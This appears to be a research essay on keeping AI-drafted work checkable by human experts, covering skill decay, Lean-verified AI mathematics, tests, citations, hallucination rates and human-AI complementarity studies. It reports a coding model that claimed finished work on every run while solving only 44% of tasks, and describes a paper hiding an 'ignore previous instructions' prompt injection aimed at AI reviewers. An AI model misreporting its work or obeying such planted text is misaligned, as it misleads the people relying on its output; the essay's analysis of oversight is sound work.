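Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, turn this idea into a formula. Let h be the share of the work that goes through a person and π the share of cases in which the machine fails. In each period she loses skill in proportion to γ(1 − h), because the machine does the rest of the work, and gains skill in proportion to φπh, because she learns when it fails. The constants γ and φ set how fast she forgets and learns. Her skill holds steady when the loss equals the gain, which happens at

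h = γ / (γ + φπ)

As the machine's failure rate (π) falls, the expert has fewer chances to learn, so she must take on a larger share of the work (h) to maintain her skill.

In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) applies the formula to software and radiology. In software, with a failure rate of 30%, people would have to work on 75% of cases to keep their skill. In radiology, with a failure rate of 10%, they would have to work on 92%. If software's failure rate fell to 1% and nothing else changed, people would have to work on 99% of cases, leaving only 1% for the machine to do alone.

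These percentages are too rough to plan a department's rota around, because Bauer chose rates of learning and forgetting that were roughly the right size and did not estimate them. The formula also assumes that people learn only from cases the machine gets wrong, so a radiologist who works through an X-ray that the machine read correctly avoids getting rusty but learns nothing new. It applies only to people who are less skilled than the machine. Singh and colleagues assume that anyone better than the machine keeps her skill however little she practises.

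The first of these assumptions matters a great deal. Bauer tries a variant in which checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure. Radiology's share drops from 92% to 67%, and would reach only 69% even if the machine never failed. The required practice still rises as the machine improves, but barely. Bauer thinks people learn almost nothing from checking correct outputs, and cites the experiment in which wrong suggestions swayed radiologists reading mammograms. But that experiment measured how well the radiologists judged the scans and didn't test what they learned from reading them.

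Employers may also have less reason to pay for practice as machines improve. In the model by Singh and colleagues, an employer whose workers can't easily leave values their skill only as a backup for when the machine fails, which happens less often as the machine improves. The employer's incentive is less clear when workers can change jobs, because they may prefer an employer who keeps them skilled.

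### Do doctors who use AI lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied procedures done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

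The study was retrospective and not randomized, so the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods. Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the drop, and that a correction to the paper restored a variable missing from the analysis.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm:

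| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's odds of finding a polyp differed significantly from its starting odds. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the odds were 1.03 times the starting odds for the less experienced doctors (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 times for the experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12).

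In Poland, the adjusted odds after AI arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian results make a loss that large unlikely among those doctors, but both studies are consistent with a smaller loss, with odds about 0.85 times the earlier odds. The trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

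The warning signs are clearer for people still learning a skill. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which high school students solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but, after losing access to it, scored lower than classmates who had never used it. They also cite programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library and ended up worse at reading and debugging code without help.

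### Keeping a reserve of skill

An organisation can let skill fade on purpose, and on average it may be right to do so. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model reviewers who work with an automated checker that sometimes goes out of service. The organisation bears the full cost of every escaped error and chooses how much practice to pay for. They simulated three checkers:

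| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the worst misses 15.0%. The danger lies in the first few periods of a checker outage, particularly if whatever broke the checker also causes more errors. The organisation with the best checker could keep its reviewers skilled enough to catch half the errors at any moment, but this would raise its costs by about 15%. It could also tell reviewers to reject drafts more readily during an outage. If they wrongly rejected 20% of good drafts instead of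 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the outage instead of 21.5%.

Retraining people after the checker fails is too late to help with the first decisions that follow. If skill fades by 10% a period and training takes four periods to work, the organisation has to start with 1.37 times the skill it needs.

Planted errors can measure this reserve of skill if reviewers sometimes check the drafts without the machine's help. The test also needs clean drafts, to count false rejections, and it has to be large. Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the clean drafts. The margin of error that Gan and Gan give for a test with 100 faulty drafts and 100 clean ones would put her true detection rate between about 31% and 69%. A single test of that size could easily miss a gradual decline.

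Some industries require practice by law. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

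Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted skill at landing by hand better than total flying hours did. The US aviation regulator had already urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

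## What can the machine do to make its work easier to check?

Bonuses and practice work on the reviewer, but a machine can also deliver drafts that are easier to check. In Lijo's search model, halving the time it takes to find an error halves the share of drafts that go out wrong. This table lists what can come with a draft, from the strongest assurance to the weakest:

| What comes with the draft | What it establishes | What the expert must still judge |
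|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the one she meant |
| Tests | The work behaves correctly in the cases tried | Whether those cases cover what matters |
| Small changes | Nothing, but she can read each one in full | Whether each is right and they fit together |
| Sources for claims | Where to look | Whether the source is real, sound and supports the claim |
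| Signals of uncertainty | Where errors are likelier, if the signals are honest | Everything the machine was confident about |

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a claim becomes a *type*, an exact specification of what a proof has to deliver, and the proof becomes a program that meets it. One such claim is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). The program for this proof takes m and n and returns m + n, along with evidence that a + b is twice that number. This match between proofs and programs is called the Curry–Howard correspondence (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

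The check has four steps:

1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean's language.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof, often using commands that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands this into a full proof with every step explicit.
4. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks each step against the rules of logic, the definitions and the theorems already proved. If one step doesn't follow, it rejects the proof.

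The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it or how. A language model can produce a thousand proofs that fail and keep one that passes.

Mathematicians needed ways to make long proofs easier to check even before AI. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, involved hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees at a leading journal could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check the proof.

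Some AI proofs are far longer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with its model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean but no traditional proof, because a printed version would be too long for anyone to check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

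Writing formal proofs used to take too long for everyday use. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of forty hours per page for undergraduate textbooks. At that rate, a 166-page paper would take 6,640 hours, or longer, since research papers are much denser than textbooks. OpenAI formalised a paper of that length in 17 hours. Comparing a person's working hours with a machine's running time overstates the saving somewhat. Mathematicians can now formalise their own work too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for verifying a paper with an ordinary subscription to a leading AI model.

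### What a pass leaves open

Lean's editor puts a double tick next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick appears even if an earlier result that the proof relies on has a gap, which Lean users mark with the word "sorry". A second command lists every assumption behind the theorem and exposes such gaps. Somebody also has to confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem, a point on the checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*

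The reference manual for Lean treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like proofs that might be designed to trick the user, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the AI has proved exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions. It builds the proof in a sealed-off environment and can check it with several independently written kernels. Using several is a sensible precaution because Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, and one bug is unlikely to affect every kernel.

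The check can also need a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is by a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

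Lean can check the proof of a statement, but not whether the statement is the intended one. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. In a careless Lean version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because there are no such primes, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A slip in a definition can make a famous conjecture easy to prove in the same way.

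Lean experts can usually spot such slips in a short statement that uses standard definitions from Mathlib, a library that people have checked carefully. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* makes it easier to compare each original statement with its Lean version by showing them side by side, and includes a notice that people still need to verify the match.

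An announcement can also overstate what was formally proved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, exists mathematically. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that the Lean code proves existence only in a weak sense. The official description of the prize problem excludes that kind of proof unless the solver also proves further properties. Checking the code again can't settle whether OpenAI proved the right theorem.

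### The classification of finite simple groups

The largest example is a formalization of the classification theorem for finite simple groups by Axiom Math, an AI company. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the *sporadic groups*. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines.

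An expert who wants to confirm what Axiom proved can skip nearly all of the project's lines of code. Xena estimates that the definitions that fix the theorem's meaning are in about 5,600 lines, or roughly one in every 7,700. Even so, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

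This reasoning rules out only one kind of error. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a bad definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition that let too much onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so somebody should still read the definitions.

An unchecked definition causes more trouble when other people build on it, because a mistake in it affects every theorem that uses it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

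Axiom's work also exposed errors in the published human proofs. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one. The errors did not overturn the classification, but authors, referees and decades of readers had missed them, so an expert who compares a machine's draft with the literature shouldn't assume that the literature is right.

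### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with full or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

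About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error on page 60, whereas a proof assistant like Lean catches it because the next step no longer follows.

Code that comes with a paper doesn't necessarily prove the paper's main result, though. Xena finds that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a real but smaller achievement. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Infobae reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data.

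Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the error rate, since Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean code. The OSVERIFY filter found repairable mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints, which fits his expectation.

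The Lean code would have been a good basis for triage. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified. Experts also have to work out what a result means, and a formal check doesn't help with that. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

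### When the code and the paper disagree

A passing Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a short, incorrect proof and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which at x = 0 equals −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT's version used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that result might have thought the written proof was sound.

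A research paper can also differ from its Lean code. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its code and found differences. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the code requires five, so the code's version is weaker. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

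According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who only needs the theorem can therefore rely on it, but one who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate has to check the written argument herself.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, partly because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous. An expert can still compare an individual paper with its code.

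### Tests and small changes

Most work has no formal statement to prove, so programmers rely on tests, which cover only the inputs somebody tried. A program with a bug that affects one input in 100 will pass 100 randomly chosen tests 37% of the time. Good testers do better by choosing awkward inputs. If the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, a misreading of the task can end up in both.

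The tests should come from a source other than the machine that wrote the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted finished work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. The expert also needs to know that the tests ran on the current version of the code, since earlier results don't show whether the last edit works.

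A machine can also divide its work into changes small enough to read properly. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, Cohen (2006) studied about 2,500 reviews at the networking company Cisco and recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the larger changes may have had fewer per line.

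Splitting work into smaller changes doesn't reduce the amount of reading, and it can hide faults in how the changes fit together. One change might switch a distance from miles to kilometres while another still uses miles, and each would look fine alone. Jarmak warns that a reviewer looking at a compact change may never see the decisions that carried the most risk. In a large organisation, neither the reviewer nor the machine inspects the whole system, so the machine should record those decisions and present them with the change.

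### Sources attached to claims

If the machine cites a source for a claim, the reviewer doesn't have to search for one. She then has to check that the source exists, is still valid and supports the claim.

A program can do most of the checking needed to confirm that a source exists, but people often skip this check. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that one in 277 published in early 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The same page describes an editorial by three editors of an education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references were invented or had the wrong journal or authors.

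A real source can still be unreliable. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, running on the older model GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A reader who checked that the links worked would not have noticed the retractions.

A reviewer has to read the relevant passage to learn whether a source supports a claim, so the machine can help by pointing to the exact sentence or table cell. She still cannot learn from any set of sources what the draft left out.

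### Why it helps when a model admits ignorance

When a model declines to answer a question instead of guessing, the expert can see that the question needs her attention, and she doesn't have to find a wrong guess among the right answers.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

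so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

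To see what these rates mean for a reviewer, suppose that each model knew the answer to 60 questions out of 100 and gave no partly right answers. Suppose also that each answer needed the same care as one of Lijo's briefs, with five minutes on average to find an error and ten hours lost if it escapes. The search model then gives these checking times:

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Share of answers given that are wrong | Total checking time |
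|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 24 | 16 | 28% | 24 hours |
| 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 20 | 20 | 25% | 23 hours |
| 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 4 | 36 | 7% | 11 hours |
| 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 2 | 38 | 3% | 6 hours |

The most cautious model leaves the expert 22 more questions to answer herself than the least cautious one does. But the least cautious model got those 22 wrong, so she would still have to correct them, and she would have to find them first.

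In reality, some models can answer more questions correctly than others. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score of 0% but be useless. The test covers short factual questions, so the rates may not carry over to a long report or a program.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026), which the company uses in training, asks Claude to do careful work even if nobody will check it, and to be honest about what it did, what it didn't do and how confident it is. Because Claude works so fast, Anthropic also wants it to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate oversight. Training has only partly achieved these aims. When Opus 5.5 didn't give a right answer, it still gave a wrong one half the time.

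### Do explanations and highlights help people find errors?

An explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and AI.

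Vasconcelos and colleagues got better results with mazes. They asked people to find the correct exit and showed some of them the AI's route. In hard mazes, where checking whether a route crosses a wall is much easier than finding the exit, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations generally help when they let a person verify the answer, and that most don't. By that standard, a mark on the scan showing where to look is a better explanation of a diagnosis than a paragraph of plausible reasons.

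Warnings about uncertainty have a similar record. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and were right more often, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

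The machine can also highlight words for people to check, but it matters which words it highlights. For *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-written code. Highlighting the words that the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the words that a separate prediction had marked as most likely to be edited made the programmers faster and their edits better targeted. A language model can give a variable name a low probability merely because many other names would do, so highlighting low-probability words can draw attention to code that doesn't need fixing.

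None of these experiments had experts review long professional drafts, so they are better evidence of how people respond to explanations and warnings than of how many errors a radiologist or senior programmer would catch.

### Machine reviewers

A second model can also review the draft. Its review helps most when it points to a specific fault that the expert can confirm quickly. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare part of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code. In under four minutes, ChatGPT described the mismatch between four and five derivatives and gave the page of the paper and the lines of code.

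A verdict alone is much less useful, because the expert still has to read the whole paper. Information Age reports that when a mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the 722 manuscripts, it called the result "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit.

Machines do worst when the work has no right answer to check. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans, since experts also disagree about such proposals. With so few pairs, the margin of error runs from about 50% to 70%, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported that two newer models scored near chance and one scored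 below it.

Adding more machine reviewers helps only if they catch different problems. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each assess 100 pieces of work. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but two graders who each passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time, and two who passed everything would always agree but catch no problems. When one of the graders in the example fails a piece of work, the other fails it only half the time.

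Authors can also manipulate a machine reviewer. Retraction Watch describes a published biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher has since retracted the paper.

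## Does an expert with a machine do better than either alone?

In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people with an AI's help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw the AI's answer before giving theirs. The AI was right 73% of the time.

Researchers call it *augmentation* when a person does better with the machine than without it, and *complementarity*, or synergy, when the pair does better than either alone. Augmentation is reason enough to use the machine if a person has to make the decision for legal or safety reasons. An organisation that keeps the person to improve accuracy needs complementarity. Many studies can't test for complementarity because they never measure the machine alone. The MASAI screening trial, for example, had no group in which the AI read scans by itself.

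### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different kinds of score on one scale, they divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary:

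| Results included | Pair compared with | Average difference (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | The better of the two | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | The better of the two | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Making decisions | The better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
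| Creating content | The better of the two | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In the experiments, people working with a machine did better on average than people alone, but not better than the stronger of the two working alone. A loss of 0.23 standard deviations would move a typical performer from the 50th percentile to about the 41st.

Whether working together helped depended heavily on who was better at the task. The researchers who ran the hotel experiment used the same set-up to test how well people and AI identified birds in photographs. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that a person who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

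The gain in creating content could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creating content and making decisions is probably not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person creating content can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each gave a complete answer to the same question, and the person then chose. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed in advance which parts each would do. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no detectable difference.

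The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. Participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because it uses the higher of the two scores that the person and the machine achieved alone, and the higher score is more likely to have been raised by luck. The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy, so they can't show what an organisation gains from having a person accountable for the result.

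### How a weaker reviewer lowers a stronger machine's accuracy

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so anyone who overrides a wrong answer makes it right, and anyone who overrides a right answer makes it wrong. Out of 100 reviews, the AI alone gets 73 right. For people to end up at 69, they must have made four more bad overrides than good ones. Suppose they made 8 good ones and 12 bad ones:

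73 + 8 − 12 = 69

In this invented example, the AI gave 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones. People overrode 16% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but there were many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

In general, if the machine's error rate is q, overriding raises accuracy only when

(share of wrong answers overridden) / (share of right answers overridden) > (1 − q) / q

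The ratio has to exceed 2.7 when the machine is wrong 27% of the time, 9 when it is wrong 10% of the time, and 99 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The first section's imaginary reviewer recognised 70% of wrong drafts and rejected 10% of right ones, a ratio of 7. If she did equally well on yes-or-no questions, she would have this effect on machines of different quality:

| Machine alone | Good overrides per 100 | Bad overrides per 100 | Machine with reviewer |
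|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 18.9 | 7.3 | 84.6% |
| 87.5% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 87.5% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 9.5 | 89.0% |
| 99% | 0.7 | 9.9 | 89.8% |

The expert improves the results as long as the machine is wrong more than one time in eight. Below that error rate, her involvement makes the results worse, and the harm grows as the machine improves.

A reviewer could avoid making the results worse than the machine's own by overriding it only when she is nearly certain it is wrong. If she never overrode it, the results would be the same as the machine's, so when a pair does worse than the machine alone, the reviewer is overriding it more often than her skill justifies. The online fact-checkers who gave the AI too little weight made this kind of mistake.

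Wrongly rejecting an answer does the most damage on yes-or-no questions, because the only alternative is wrong. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a report can still write another correct one, which wastes time but doesn't add an error.

### What choosing between two answers can achieve

If people's mistakes on the bird photographs were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong on about 5% of photographs (19% of 27%), and someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would score 95%. The actual participants scored 90%, better than either alone but below 95%. If the person and the AI had made all their mistakes on the same photographs, choosing well between them could not have helped.

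Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses that ceiling as a stricter test of complementarity. The usual test compares the pair with whichever of the two does better on average, while the stricter one compares it with whichever does better on each case. A reviewer who only picks one of two answers can't pass the stricter test, because the best she can do is match the better answer every time. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it shows that no training can get a reviewer past this limit if she can only accept or replace a draft.

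Numerical estimates leave more room. If the machine estimates 90, the expert estimates 120 and the truth is 100, their average of 105 is closer than either. Suppose the pair reports machine + w × (expert − machine) over many cases. The weight w that minimises the squared error is

w = Σ (truth − machine)(expert − machine) / Σ (expert − machine)²

The expert's judgment should get some weight whenever her disagreements with the machine tend to point towards the truth. She can be less accurate than the machine overall and still improve its estimates.

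### Did the experiments let people learn?

It is hard to learn when to override a machine without finding out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included a condition that gave participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. They estimated how the pair compared with the better of the two, again in standard deviations (95% credible intervals in brackets):

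| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback may teach people which explanations to distrust, but the evidence is weak. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with zero, and the +0.30 estimate is based on 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

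Berger and colleagues also found, in case-by-case data from three studies, that people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. This brings the pair's accuracy up towards the machine's. To exceed the machine's accuracy, people also have to learn where it fails.

Many experts get little feedback at work, but planted errors could supply some.

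### Newer experiments with generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, with almost no overlap. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces this gap to 0.20.

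The loss is not limited to older AI. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the experiments probably used weaker models than today's. If AI now outperforms its reviewers by a wider margin, their overrides should cause a larger loss, unless they have also learned to override less.

Pairs came closer to outperforming both the person and the AI working alone when each handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). This fits Woods's doubt about having a person do the same job as the machine. The evidence is tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work.

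*AutoAnalysis* is a case of AI-drafted work that experts could not check in full. AI agents found the papers, screened more than 15,000 records and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company also checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no mistakes in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if that check missed nothing, finding no mistakes in 30 papers can't rule out mistakes in up to about 10% of the full set.

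### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

People can also do worse with a machine than they would have done alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly, which is why they chose it. Lijo gives the results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
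| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Across both AI groups, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the machine, but these consultants did worse with GPT-4 despite their skill. The group that received an overview of prompting did worst. The overview may have made them trust GPT-4 more, though these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

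Lijo works out how cheap a mistake would have to be for the faster work to pay off. The group with the overview saved 11.5 minutes per task and gave 0.245 more wrong answers per task, so the break-even cost is

11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes per wrong answer

For the other group, GPT-4 saved time overall only if somebody could find and undo a wrong answer in less than 49 minutes. Doing the whole task without AI took 38 minutes, and a wrong recommendation to a client could easily take days to correct.

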